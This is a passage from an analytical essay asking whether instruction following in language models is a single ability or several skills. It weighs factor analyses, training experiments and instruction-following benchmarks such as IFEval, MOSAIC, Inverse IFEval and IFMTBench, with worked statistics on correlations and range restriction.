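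One possible explanation is that preference training teaches models to write pleasing answers rather than meet exact word counts, in which case the IFEval factor is narrower than "doing what people ask". The labels may also be wrong. Hardy and colleagues say the labels' quality is unknown and warn against causal interpretations. The chat effect is also less stable than the chat-template effect, varying by about 0.5.

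A third possibility is that the chat-template label partly reflects how well a model writes a complete, well-formed reply, as opposed to choosing among options. Only two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, IFEval and MATH, require a model to write out its answer. The other four are multiple choice. The label goes with higher scores on the IFEval and MATH factors, lower scores on GPQA and MuSR, and almost no difference on the remaining two. A template also changes the form of the prompt a model receives, so some of the 1.82 could come from the test conditions.

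The correlations that remain in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* after accounting for the general factor fit this explanation. IFEval correlates at −0.21 with GPQA, −0.16 with MuSR and 0.12 with MATH. The paper suggests that IFEval and MATH correlate positively because both require a model to handle technical notation such as LaTeX, and describes the negative correlations as harder to interpret. Hardy and colleagues suspect a trade-off in which training that improves instruction following harms flexible reasoning. A difference between written and multiple-choice tests would produce all three correlations without that trade-off.

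### A causal chain with instruction following in the middle

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, used more than 1,500 models from the same leaderboard to investigate which capabilities cause which others.

A fine-tuned model inherits much of its performance from its base model, the pretrained model it started from. If one base is better than another at everything, the models fine-tuned from it will be too, and capabilities may seem connected only because of differences between the bases. Jin and colleagues therefore compared models fine-tuned from the same base. The four bases were Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion.

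They assumed that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities, with the same weights for every base. They also assumed that the capabilities form a chain of causes, whose strengths can differ between bases. With three capabilities, the chain is

- capability 1 = source 1,
- capability 2 = a × capability 1 + source 2,
- capability 3 = b × capability 1 + c × capability 2 + source 3.

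For each base model, Jin and colleagues used a standard method, independent component analysis, to find combinations of benchmark scores that behave like independent sources. Each source stands for whatever affects one capability directly. They then searched for a single set of capabilities consistent with the sources found for all four base models.

Three capabilities described the data well. The first correlated with BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, the second with IFEval, and the third with MATH. Jin and colleagues interpret them as general reasoning, instruction following and advanced mathematical reasoning. On this account, instruction following depends partly on general capability and partly on a separate factor, and it contributes to mathematics. They also found that the computing power used in training is less closely related to instruction following than to the more basic capabilities.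 This agrees with Hardy and colleagues' results, in which the slope for model size was flat.

One way to test a causal chain is to intervene on it. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models on about 500 examples of IFEval's instruction data, and the models' scores on the hardest MATH problems rose noticeably. The examples presumably taught the models little mathematics. Jin and colleagues suggest that some gains on MATH after training may reflect better instruction following, because a model can lose marks for not presenting its answer in the required format.

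This is some of the best evidence that the IFEval factor extends beyond IFEval. A quirk of IFEval's scoring program couldn't raise scores on a mathematics test. But the benefit could have come from learning to write complete answers in a set form, which is format compliance. We can't tell from the experiment whether the models also became better at inferring goals or using context.

The middle capability is less clearly defined than its name suggests, because many causal chains fit the scores equally well. For example, one could replace capability 2 with a mixture of capabilities 1 and 2, adjust the links to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The data therefore don't settle how much general reasoning belongs in "instruction following", a question central to the distinct-ability view.

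The link from the first capability to the second also depends on which models are included. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the second and third capabilities stayed much the same, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. They conclude that the link from the second capability to the third is more robust.

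### A factor that language models named

Both studies rely on one leaderboard. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, collected their own scores for 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. They call the fourth "instruction following and generation" and describe it as a distinct skill that comes from instruction tuning.

None of the 44 tasks is a dedicated test of instruction following. To name each factor, Maimon and colleagues gave language models a list of the tasks that loaded most strongly on it, with short descriptions, and asked for a label describing the factor as a skill. The researchers then refined the suggestions. Rewording the request did not change the interpretations, but this shows only that the naming procedure is consistent.

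According to Maimon and colleagues, the tasks with high loadings on the fourth factor are TruthfulQA and SQuALITY. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular misconception, which a good answer avoids. SQuALITY involves summarizing long documents, and it also has a loading of 0.78 on a different factor, for faithful summaries and numerical precision. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a loading of −0.32 on the fourth factor. One could equally call this factor "truthfulness in written answers", and the longer name in the paper's own table, "Truthful Instruction Generation", already includes truthfulness.

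The factor also differs from the one in Hardy and colleagues' study in its relation to model size. It correlates with size at 0.72, and none of the other seven factors is noticeably related to size. If both studies' factors measured the same ability, it would be odd for only one to depend on size.

Much of that correlation comes from a single model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on the factor. Across 60 models, the squared deviations add up to 60 in these units, and Gemini alone contributes 5.2² = 27, or about 45% of the factor's variance. Maimon and colleagues refitted the analysis five times, each time leaving out a random 30% of the models, and always recovered all eight factors with little change. That stability doesn't show that the factor is named correctly.

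Maimon and colleagues also chose a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated. This method has no general factor and tends to spread any general ability over several factors. The separation between "instruction following" and "general language understanding" in their results is therefore partly an assumption. Their study is good evidence that 44 tasks reflect more than one thing, but it provides little evidence about instruction following.

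### Instruction following from responses alone

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) approaches the question through training. Ordinary instruction tuning shows a model pairs of requests and responses, so that it learns which response suits which request. Hewitt and colleagues trained only on the responses. This "response tuning" cannot teach a model to connect requests with responses, and Hewitt expected the resulting model to produce nonsense.

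The response-tuned models still followed a wide range of instructions. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers to a request is better, they beat instruction-tuned versions of the same models more than 40% of the time. The pretrained models won less than 10% of the time, and evenly matched models would each win 50%. The experiments used OLMo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, both small and old by current standards.

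The explanation seems to be that pretrained models can already match requests with responses. Hewitt and colleagues found that, given an instruction, these models assign a higher probability to a good response to it than to a good response to a different one. But they assign even higher probabilities to other text, such as another question, so they rarely produce the good response without further training.

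Narrow training had a similar effect. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a single kind of task, such as poems, recipes, school mathematics or short Python programs. The model trained on mathematics still gave a mostly normal recipe when asked for tiramisu, and the model trained on poems did not answer everything in verse. Only training on chess games failed to produce general instruction following.

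In the last experiment, they did no training at all. They wrote three rules and multiplied the pretrained model's probability for each possible next word by a probability based on the rules:

p(word) = p_pretrained(word) × p_rules(word) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules gradually make it more likely that the response ends, make certain words and symbols less likely, and discourage repetition. With them, Llama 2 beat a version of itself tuned on about 1,000 request-and-response pairs 24% of the time.

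These results can support the view that instruction following is one ability. A single small change makes a model respond sensibly to requests for recipes, advice and code, so the model must have lacked something that all of these requests need. Training on poems also helps with recipes, which we would not expect if each kind of instruction needed its own skill.

But a change in output style explains the results at least as well. The three rules don't refer to what the user asked. They lead the model to stop at a sensible point, avoid certain phrases and repeat itself less, while all the information about which answer suits the request comes from pretraining. On this reading, working out an answer is part of general capability, and tuning makes the model use it. Instruction following would then be more of a tendency than an ability, like the willingness of someone who knows the way to give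 a stranger directions.

The second reading seems more plausible for broad requests, though not necessarily for difficult constraints. AlpacaEval scores each answer as a whole, so a response that ends in the right place and reads well can win even if it misses a word limit. The win rates therefore don't show that three rules can teach a model to count words. The gap between 24% and 50% also means that instruction tuning may teach something more.

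If tuning mainly teaches models a style, it should create a large gap between tuned and untuned models but much smaller differences among tuned ones. Hardy and colleagues' largest effect on the IFEval factor comes from a yes-or-no label for whether a model was tuned, which fits this explanation. Refitting their analysis to instruction-tuned models only would test it. If the IFEval factor almost disappeared, it would be of little use for comparing commercial chatbots, all of which have had this kind of training. If substantial differences remained, style could not be the whole explanation.

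### The problem of having only one test

The main objection to this view is that both leaderboard studies include only one instruction-following test, IFEval, so the IFEval factor could reflect anything that test's prompts have in common. It could reflect, for example, the ability to count words, recognition of 25 familiar types of constraint, or training on similar prompts. IFEval's narrowness may even make the factor look better, since Hardy and colleagues observe that benchmarks with clearly defined tasks give clearer signals.

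More models would not solve the problem. Suppose that the true structure is

IFEval score = general part + s × instruction following + t × IFEval peculiarity + error,

where all the parts are independent and instruction following and the peculiarity each have variance 1. The two together contribute s² + t² to the variation in scores. If this comes to 0.40, then s² could be 0.36 and t² 0.04, or the other way round. With IFEval as the only instruction-following test, the two cases look identical however many models take it.

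A second instruction-following test would distinguish the two cases, provided that it doesn't share IFEval's peculiarity. If it has the same s as IFEval, the correlation between the two tests should be s² higher than the general factor alone would produce. That difference is 0.36 in the first case, where most of the IFEval factor is instruction following, and 0.04 in the second. Three or more such tests would be better, because one could then estimate how strongly each depends on the ability without assuming that they all depend on it equally.

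Defenders of a distinct ability can point to the gain on MATH after training on IFEval's examples, which shows that something learned from those examples is useful elsewhere. Hewitt and colleagues also saw instruction following spread across many kinds of request without training on IFEval's constraints. And if the IFEval factor were only skill at counting words, it is not obvious why it would depend so strongly on instruction tuning and so little on model size. These points make it unlikely that the factor is only a quirk of the test, but it could still be a fairly narrow skill of producing complete answers in the required form.

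The choice of further tests matters as much as their number. InfoBench would be more informative than IFBench because IFBench's scoring is so similar to IFEval's, and a test of unstated goals or long conversations would challenge the view more strongly. Researchers have also looked inside models for "instruction-following dimensions", which are patterns of activity that should not depend on any one benchmark's scoring.

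Specifying the expected factor structure in advance would also help. Kearns acknowledges that his analysis was exploratory, meaning that he let the data determine how tests and factors were related, and he recommends confirmatory analysis for future work. For instruction following, researchers would specify that IFEval, InfoBench and a test of long conversations load on one factor in addition to the general factor, while MATH and MMLU-Pro load only on the general factor. If the scores did not fit this structure, the researchers could not defend the claim of a distinct ability by renaming the factor.

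## The view that several skills share one name

Different instructions make different demands on a model. To keep to a word limit, it has to track length as it writes and stop in time. To produce a list, it only has to put the right mark at the start of each line. A formal tone affects nearly every choice of word. "Answer in English if the painting contains an animal" requires knowing what the painting shows and choosing the language accordingly. "Don't use bullet points" requires the model to avoid something it learned to do in training. There is no obvious reason why a model good at one of these things should be good at the others.

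Models may also learn each skill from different examples. A model trained on thousands of formatted answers gets a lot of practice making lists but almost none avoiding them. If so, each model should have its own strengths and weaknesses, which a single score would hide.

### Uneven compliance in MOSAIC

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such profiles with a benchmark called MOSAIC. Each of its 4,000 prompts asks for a short business text, such as a marketing email or an internal memo, about one of eight products. Each prompt also sets 1 to 20 constraints, drawn from a pool of 21 in five categories: formatting, lexical (word choice and readability), syntactic, semantic, and business or legal. Among prompts with the same number of constraints, each of the 21 appears about equally often. Programs check the first three categories, and GPT-4o-mini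 judges the other two. Its agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts.

The results cover seven models, which Purpura and colleagues ran in November 2025, although the paper's abstract mentions five. The table shows how often each model met six of the constraints, in per cent.

| Constraint | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
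|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a clear purpose (semantic) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Support every claim (semantic) | 79 | 80 | 93 | 81 | 80 | 78 | 93 |
| Use lists with dashes (formatting) | 97 | 99 | 34 | 75 | 7 | 42 | 66 |
| Use two or three paragraphs (formatting) | 76 | 81 | 99 | 57 | 95 | 99 | 85 |
| Reach a set reading ease (lexical) | 77 | 81 | 68 | 78 | 42 | 54 | 60 |
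| Avoid listed words (lexical) | 82 | 81 | 91 | 75 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

Every model wrote texts with a clear purpose, but none reliably reached a given level of readability. Compliance with the list constraint ranged from 7% to 99%. The commercial models did no better overall than the small open ones, which counts against the view that these scores mostly reflect general capability. Purpura and colleagues conclude that compliance "is not a monolithic capability".

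### Uneven scores and reversed orders

Uneven scores are not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose model A meets 90% of format constraints and 60% of content constraints, and model B meets 80% and 50%. Both models are 30 points worse on content, but A is ahead on both tests. The content test may just be harder. A common way to model this is

pass rate = L[slope × (ability − difficulty)],

where L is an S-shaped curve, L(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that runs from 0 to 1. Give B an ability of 0 and A an ability of 1. A content test with difficulty 0 and slope 0.41 produces pass rates of 50% and 60%. A format test with difficulty −1.71 and slope 0.81 produces 80% and 90%. One ability fits all four numbers exactly.

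Suppose model C meets 90% of format constraints and 50% of content constraints, while model D meets 75% and 70%, so C does better on format and D on content. A single ability that helps with both kinds of constraint cannot produce this result, however hard each kind is, because the model with more of it would have the higher pass rate on both.

A reversal like this matters only if it is larger than sampling error. With 400 prompts per test, the standard errors of the two gaps are about 2.6 and 3.4 points, so gaps of 15 and 20 points are far too large to be chance. With 20 prompts per test, the standard errors would be about 12 and 15 points, and the reversal could easily be chance.

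Even a large reversal might come from a quirk of one test. The one-factor model has an error term for such quirks, so it can accommodate a few reversals while most of the variation still comes from one ability. Reversals are evidence of several skills only if they follow a pattern. A language model that is ahead on one counting task should also be ahead on others, even if it is behind on tone.

### Reversals in the MOSAIC results

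Each MOSAIC constraint applies to about 2,000 responses per model, so gaps of more than about three points are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B is 65 points ahead of Qwen3 8B at making lists, but Qwen3 is 19 points ahead at keeping to two or three paragraphs.

This reversal may have a mechanical cause. The program that counts paragraphs starts a new one at every line break, so a list of five items can count as five paragraphs. About 63% of the prompts with one of these constraints also contain the other, so a model that makes proper lists could lose marks on the paragraph limit. That may not be the whole explanation, because success on one constraint correlated with success on the other in Qwen3's own responses (0.59).

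A comparison between Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash avoids the problem. Llama is 27 points ahead at reaching the set reading ease, which a formula calculates, and Gemini is 19 points ahead at avoiding listed words. The two requirements don't interfere with each other, and neither check relies on a judge model. So a single ability alone cannot explain the MOSAIC results.

Both reversals, however, are within a category. Lists and paragraph limits are both "formatting", and reading ease and listed words are both "lexical". Across the seven models, scores on the first pair correlate at about −0.66 and scores on the second at about −0.73. Picking pairs for their reversals exaggerates the negative correlation, and seven models are too few to estimate it reliably. But if formatting were one skill and word choice another, scores on the constraints within each category should correlate positively.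 MOSAIC's results look more like a collection of separate habits than five skills.

Some of the lowest scores probably don't reflect a lack of skill. DeepSeek-R1 8B met the list constraint only 7% of the time, but a model that can write a coherent product review can almost certainly start a line with a dash. It may tend to use another layout, or follow other constraints when they compete with the list. Qwen3's responses, for example, often left out a required opening marker when they put the text in JSON, a data format with strict punctuation.

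Purpura and colleagues also found less mechanical conflicts between constraints. For nearly all the models, having to use given keywords made it harder to reach the required reading ease, presumably because phrases such as "noise cancellation" are long. These correlations compare responses by the same model, so they show which constraints conflict, but not whether models that are good at meeting one constraint are also good at meeting the other.

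### Number and position

The number of constraints also affected the ranking. With up to about six constraints, Qwen3 had the highest average compliance. With more than 15, nearly all the models did worse, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell the most. Keeping track of many requirements may therefore be a separate skill from meeting any one of them. But longer lists also contain more conflicts, and a model could do worse on them because it resolves conflicts badly.

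The effect of a constraint's position also varied by model. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. The advantage for early constraints is hard to interpret because later positions occur only in prompts with more constraints, which are harder. Every prompt has a constraint in position 1, but only the prompts with 20 constraints, about 200 of the 4,000, have one in position 20. This difference alone could make compliance fall along the list. It cannot explain the advantage for later constraints, which goes in the opposite direction.

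A model that attends mainly to the start of a list will miss whatever comes last, whether a word limit or a tone. The differences in position are therefore evidence that models handle long instructions differently, but not that counting words and matching a tone are separate skills.

### Answering with a letter, a number or a Roman numeral

MOSAIC's prompts are complicated, so Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested one of the simplest instructions possible. They gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and told them to respond with only the label of the right option. The labels were letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and a response counted only if it matched the right label exactly.

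On MMLU, average accuracy on the same questions was 63% with numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. Phi-3 14B scored 64% with numbers and 0% with letters. Llama 3.1 70B beat its 1-billion-parameter relative with numbers, 81% to 45%, but scored only 8% with Roman numerals, much worse than random guessing, while the smaller model scored 40%. Lim and Lim ran the 70B models on only 5% of the questions, but that is about 700, enough to rule out chance.

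These scores depend on both choosing the correct answer and writing it in the right form. Lim and Lim also measured form alone, as the share of MMLU-Pro responses that were any permitted label, correct or not. With numbers, the large Llama model scored 100% and the small one 99%. With Roman numerals, they scored 11% and 78%. The small model is far better with Roman numerals and almost level with numbers, so the large reversal in the accuracy scores disappears. The large model's lead in accuracy with numbers came from its greater knowledge.

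The form scores look quite unified. Across the 20 models, compliance with letters and compliance with Roman numerals correlate at about 0.97. In many of the failures, the model gave numbers instead of the requested labels, which suggests a single habit that only some models can suppress. The study is therefore good evidence that format compliance is separate from knowledge, but weak evidence that format compliance itself consists of several skills.

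The habit seems to begin in pretraining. In ten comparisons between tuned models and their untuned versions, tuning raised average accuracy in nine but narrowed the gap between label types in only five. Showing the models three worked examples did not help significantly either. All the models were open and compressed to run on a small computer, and Lim and Lim note that proprietary models have followed instructions better.

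### Instructions that go against habit

An earlier experiment tested directly whether models can override what they have learned. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, gave models simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and told them which word to use for each answer. The "verbalizer" is this pairing of answers with words. Some pairings were natural, such as "positive" for a positive review. Others were neutral, such as "foo", or flipped, such as "negative" for a positive review.

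With natural and neutral words, larger models generally did better. With flipped words, the effect of size depended on the family: the GPT and Vicuna models improved, OPT-IML got worse, and Flan-T5 got worse and then better. The larger OPT-IML model therefore did better than the smaller one on ordinary instructions but worse on flipped ones. The GPT models' improvement on flipped words is evidence against explaining this difference by a single ability that always strengthens habits as it grows, and so helps on one test and hurts on the other.

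*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to eight kinds of instruction that go against a model's training. Some ask for code without comments, advice with no list or paragraph breaks, or sentences with a set number of typos. One kind asks the model to get exactly five of ten easy questions right. Another changes the request several times within one message. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and other language models judge the responses.

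The 13 models rank quite differently on Inverse IFEval than on IFEval. In the most striking change, two versions of Qwen3-235B swap order. The "Instruct" version, which answers directly, is 5th on IFEval and 13th on Inverse IFEval. The "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, is 10th on IFEval and 8th on Inverse IFEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model time to plan around an unusual constraint and correct its draft. However, ranks don't show how far apart the models' scores are, and a gap of several places on IFEval may amount to only a few points.

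The scores on the eight types are more informative. On "question correction", GPT-OSS-120B scored 66% and Claude 4 Opus (with reasoning) scored 30%. On deliberately incorrect answers, GPT-OSS scored 33% and Claude scored 90%. The first gap is about four times its standard error and the second about ten times. The order also reverses in the Chinese version. Across all 22 models, scores on the two types correlate at about 0.03 in English and −0.04 in Chinese.

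With four of the types, it is possible to carry out the four-test check for a single factor, which requires the three products of paired correlations to be equal. In the English results, they are:

- question correction with incorrect answers, and typos with changed requests: 0.03 × 0.87 = 0.03,
- question correction with typos, and incorrect answers with changed requests: 0.43 × 0.59 = 0.25,
- question correction with changed requests, and incorrect answers with typos: 0.59 × 0.78 = 0.46.

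These are too far apart for one factor to fit well, although choosing two types because they disagree makes a poor fit more likely, and many of the models are closely related. Models that do well at making deliberate typos also tend to do well at keeping track of a changing request (a correlation of 0.87), even though the two tasks seem to have little in common.

The disagreement may have more to do with question correction than with instruction following. In question correction, a multiple-choice question has no correct option, and a good response points that out. A model that picks the closest option has arguably done as it was told. But the ranking of GPT-OSS and the Chinese model Doubao-Seed-1.6 also reverses between two explicit instructions. GPT-OSS is 31 points ahead at avoiding lists and paragraph breaks, and 51 points behind at giving incorrect answers when told to.

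Even this may be a difference in tendency. GPT-OSS surely knows a wrong answer to "What do we call a baby dog?", so it may avoid stating something false, or lose count of its wrong answers. In the preprint of the same paper, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), the researchers let five models answer each question 32 times and kept the best response. Four of the five then scored about 90 or higher. This test is generous, since a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32. But it does show that models can usually produce the right response, so the difference between them is how often they do.

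### A category is a guess about a skill

Benchmark designers have been dividing instruction following into parts for years. *FollowEval* (Jing, Jin and colleagues, 2023), an early example, names five dimensions: string manipulation, commonsense reasoning, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and response constraints. Experts wrote 200 questions in English and Chinese. One asks which Chinese character results from turning another upside down.

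Every question in Jing and colleagues' test involves more than one of five dimensions, and a response passes only if it gets everything right. They report a single accuracy for each model in each language (GPT-4 averaged 78% and people 100%). The results therefore don't show how well a model did on each dimension, and two models with opposite strengths could get the same accuracy.

Separate scores for each category would help, but they would not show that the categories are skills. Designers usually group instructions by subject, but a model may not process them that way. MOSAIC puts short sentences under "syntactic" and short paragraphs under "formatting", although both involve keeping a unit of text short. Inverse IFEval groups instructions by the habit they oppose. Another team could sort the same prompts by whether they require counting and get equally plausible categories with different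 averages.

A category is best treated as a hypothesis that could be wrong. If it corresponds to a skill, scores on its constraints should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and less with scores on constraints from other categories (discriminant validity), even when other people write new constraints for it. Constraints in the designer's categories should also correlate more strongly with each other than constraints in random groups, like those Hardy and colleagues used. Probing studies, which look for signs of separate skills in a model's internal activity, offer a check that doesn't depend on how anyone sorts the prompts.

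MOSAIC covers too few models for the first of these checks. Purpura and colleagues could run it by specifying the expected groups in advance and giving the same 21 constraints to a hundred models. Even then, the results would mostly concern stated constraints, but the separate-skills view also includes the larger claim that obeying such constraints is a different skill from working out goals or using context.

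## Do instruction-following benchmarks rank models alike?

If instruction following is one ability, instruction-following benchmarks should rank models alike, and should agree with one another more than with tests of knowledge. This is a broader test than comparing categories of constraint within one benchmark. Few researchers have set out to run it, but several papers report scores for the same models on two or more instruction-following benchmarks, which is enough to calculate how well the benchmarks agree.

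Two statistics are common. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of models. Two benchmarks agree about a pair if the same model is ahead on both, and

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs.

A tau of 0.75 means that the benchmarks rank 87.5% of the pairs of models in the same order. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation, calculated from the models' ranks instead of their scores. Both run from −1 to 1, but tau is usually closer to zero for the same data, so a tau from one study is not directly comparable with a Spearman correlation from another.

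### IFEval, IFBench and emotional intelligence

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, ran 11 open models from four families on 15 benchmarks to measure the quality of the benchmarks. They grouped IFEval and IFBench under "knowledge and understanding", together with MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence).

The rank correlation (tau) between IFEval and IFBench was 0.75. With MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, it was 0.57 for IFEval and 0.43 for IFBench. The two instruction-following tests agreed with each other more than either agreed with MMLU-Pro, as we would expect if instruction following is a distinct ability. But IFEval agreed more with EQ-Bench (0.80) than with IFBench.

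Qian and colleagues did not calculate partial correlations, but the usual formula also works for tau, and their table contains the numbers it needs. With MMLU-Pro held fixed, the partial tau of IFEval and IFBench is

(0.75 − 0.57 × 0.43) / √[(1 − 0.57²) × (1 − 0.43²)] = 0.68.

Knowledge leaves much of the agreement between IFEval and IFBench unexplained. However, the same calculation gives 0.69 for IFEval and EQ-Bench, and only 0.38 for IFBench and EQ-Bench. Apart from knowledge, IFEval has as much in common with EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, as with IFBench, another test of verifiable constraints.

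The overlap between IFEval and EQ-Bench may come from how the benchmarks were scored. Qian and colleagues used exact match or ran code, so a model also loses points on EQ-Bench if its answer can't be parsed. This explanation is simpler than a broad ability behind both benchmarks. Such an ability is plausible, since judging what people feel is close to inferring their goals, but then IFBench should share more with EQ-Bench than it does.

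### Taus that do not match the scores

The paper's tables are inconsistent on these figures. The main table gives each benchmark's average tau with the other four in its group as 0.75 for IFEval and 0.71 for IFBench, but averaging the pairwise taus gives 0.69 and 0.55. Another table matches these lower values and gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.80 for IFBench's average.

The paper also lists every model's score, and the taus calculated from those scores are mostly higher than the published ones. The table shows both sets of taus and the partial taus calculated from each.

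| Pair of benchmarks | Published tau | Tau from the listed scores | Partial tau from published taus | Partial tau from listed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval and IFBench | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| IFEval and EQ-Bench | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| IFBench and EQ-Bench | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| IFEval and MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.77 | – | – |
| IFBench and MMLU-Pro | 0.43 | 0.78 | – | – |

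Qian and colleagues do not explain the difference. With the listed scores, knowledge accounts for more of the agreement, but the partial tau between IFEval and IFBench is still 0.61.

The partial tau of 0.61 depends heavily on one model and drops to 0.35 without it. That model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, scores 15 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro but 3 points lower on IFEval and 7 points lower on IFBench. This is good evidence that a model can know more yet follow constraints less well, which would sometimes happen if following constraints were a distinct ability. But a result that changes this much when one of 11 models is left out can't settle whether a distinct ability exists.

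Qian and colleagues treat a low average tau as a sign of a poor benchmark. That makes sense for five mathematics tests, but a low tau between IFBench and MMLU-Pro could mean that IFBench is noisy or that it measures something other than knowledge. Discriminant validity requires some disagreement of this kind.

### Following instructions while translating

IFEval and IFBench are so similar that a comparison with a very different instruction test is more useful. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, provides such a test. In its 7,344 items, a model must translate between seven languages while following further instructions, such as using a glossary's terms, leaving code untranslated, or writing formally. Some items also include background that settles the meaning of an ambiguous word, so the benchmark tests a limited form of context use.

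Programs check the requirements with a clear pass or fail, and a language model grades style and the use of background from 0 to 5. The score for an item is

(product of the pass-or-fail checks) × (average grade for style and background).

Each check is scored 1 or 0, and a single failure makes the whole score zero. For example, a translation with the right tone but a broken data file scores zero.

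Sun and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from one with 0.8 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The translation-instruction score had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with IFEval and 0.87 with IFBench. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median of 0.73 for benchmarks of all kinds, even though the three tests use very different tasks. But the smallest model came last and Gemini came first on all three tests, so some of the agreement probably comes from model size.

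The benchmark also includes a check on discriminant validity, because Sun and colleagues measured the quality of each translation separately with an automatic metric, xCOMET-XXL. The instruction and quality scores rank the models in nearly the same order, although Sun and colleagues describe translation quality and instruction following as only loosely connected, and the instruction scores vary far more. In the published results, the Spearman correlation between the two scores is 0.94 for items with one constraint and 0.93 for items with several. The instruction score's corresponding correlations with IFEval are 0.88 and 0.92, so it agrees with translation quality at least as well as with another instruction test. The instruction and quality scores come from the same responses, which may raise their agreement somewhat.

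### Why agreement falls among the best models

Among the eight models with the highest translation-instruction scores, the correlation dropped to 0.65 with IFEval and 0.55 with IFBench. (The paper's introduction gives 0.67 and 0.52, but its results table supports the figures used here.) Sun and colleagues conclude that general instruction benchmarks no longer predict how well strong models follow translation instructions. The lower correlations are a fair warning to someone choosing among those eight models, but they are much weaker evidence that the tests measure different abilities.

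Even if two tests measure the same ability, their scores correlate less when the models being compared are more alike, an effect called range restriction. Suppose each test score is the sum of a model's ability, with a variance of 92, and its own random error, with a variance of 8. Across all models, the two tests correlate at 92 / (92 + 8) = 0.92. In a group of models whose abilities are spread half as widely, the variance of ability falls to a quarter, or 23, while the error variance stays at 8. The correlation falls to 23 / (23 + 8) = 0.74 because error now accounts for a larger share of the differences between scores.

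A standard formula predicts the size of the drop when someone selects models by their scores on one of the tests:

restricted correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where r is the correlation among all the models and u is the standard deviation of that test's scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation among all the models. In the results of Sun and colleagues, the standard deviation of the translation-instruction scores falls from 16.4 points among all 15 models to 5.0 among the top eight, so u is 0.30. The formula then predicts a correlation of about 0.58 with IFEval and 0.47 with IFBench. The observed values of 0.65 and 0.55 are slightly higher.

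The prediction is rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations and assumes a straight-line relation between the tests, with equal scatter throughout. With only eight models, a 95% interval around 0.65 would also run from about −0.1 to 0.9. Still, one ability and a narrower range would be enough to produce a drop this large.

IFEval and IFBench show why the range of scores matters more than the quality of the models. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.91 among all 15 models and at 0.89 among the same top eight. IFBench scores are spread almost as widely among these eight (from 35% to 71%) as among all 15, so the high correlation among the top eight doesn't necessarily mean that the two English benchmarks share an ability that the translation benchmark doesn't measure.

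Specialised training also had an effect. Two of the top eight models are Hy-MT2 models, which Tencent trained for translation. Hy-MT2 7B came third of the eight on translation instructions, sixth on IFEval and last on IFBench. Among the other six models, the correlation between translation instructions and each general benchmark is 0.77. This is consistent with training improving how a model follows translation instructions more than how it follows others, but six models are too few to establish that this happens in general.

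### Twenty-four versions of six models

*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (UTU Team, Tencent, 2025) tests a training method on seven instruction benchmarks: IFEval, ComplexBench, FollowBench, InfoBench, CELLO, CFBench and FB-Bench. The main results table has 24 complete rows, but they come from only six starting models, each listed once unmodified and then in two to four modified versions. For some versions, the team changed only the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason before it answers. For others, they trained the model further.

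The team did not report correlations between the benchmarks, so the Spearman correlations here are calculated from the table. IFEval's correlations with the other six benchmarks range from 0.63 to 0.82. CFBench, ComplexBench, FB-Bench, FollowBench and InfoBench correlate more strongly with one another, at 0.77 to 0.96.

These rows are no more independent than the near-copies Hardy and colleagues warned about. Every version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beats every version of the 1.5-billion-parameter one on ComplexBench and FollowBench, so differences between the starting models account for much of the agreement. Subtracting each starting model's score from the scores of its changed versions removes these differences and leaves 18 changes per benchmark. A positive correlation between these changes means that versions that gained more on one benchmark tended to gain more on the other.

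| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation of scores (24 rows) | Correlation of changes (18 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval and ComplexBench | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| IFEval and FollowBench | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| IFEval and InfoBench | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| ComplexBench and FollowBench | 0.94 | 0.68 |
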